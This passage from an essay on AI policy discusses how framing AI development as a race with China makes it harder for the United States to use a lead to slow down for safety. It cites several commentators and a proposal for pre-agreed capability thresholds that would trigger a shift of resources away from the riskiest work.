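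She also describes how the measure of the race can change. When tests show Chinese models months behind, people who expect China to win point to its talent, data, electricity or widespread use of AI. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, a trend that worried Aschenbrenner in 2024. But industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and China lacks the advanced chips to use much more of it for AI. Qian thinks few of these advantages would let China take the lead during a slowdown. They can still keep officials anxious, because China will always be ahead in some part of the contest.

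Leavy's response to Amodei's essay ran in UnHerd under the headline *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. If every month of delay is a gift to the enemy, a larger lead does not make delay acceptable, because it only means the leader has more to give away.

Race framing is not the only obstacle to using a lead for safety. Officials who do not believe in a final victory might still fear an authoritarian government with better AI, and they could not measure their lead precisely enough to use it with confidence. Qian's account also rests on conversations during one trip. Some people, including Amodei, accept much of the framing and still want to slow down. Astral Codex Ten argues that the delay from safety rules would be too short to decide a race in which the United States has so much more computing power.

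A government could more easily use a lead for safety if it decided in advance what would trigger a slowdown. Fist and colleagues suggest defining the points at which automated AI research would become seriously dangerous, and shifting companies' resources away from the riskiest work when AI reaches one of those points. Officials would then have to agree on what the systems can do, which evaluators can test, rather than on how large a lead over China is enough.
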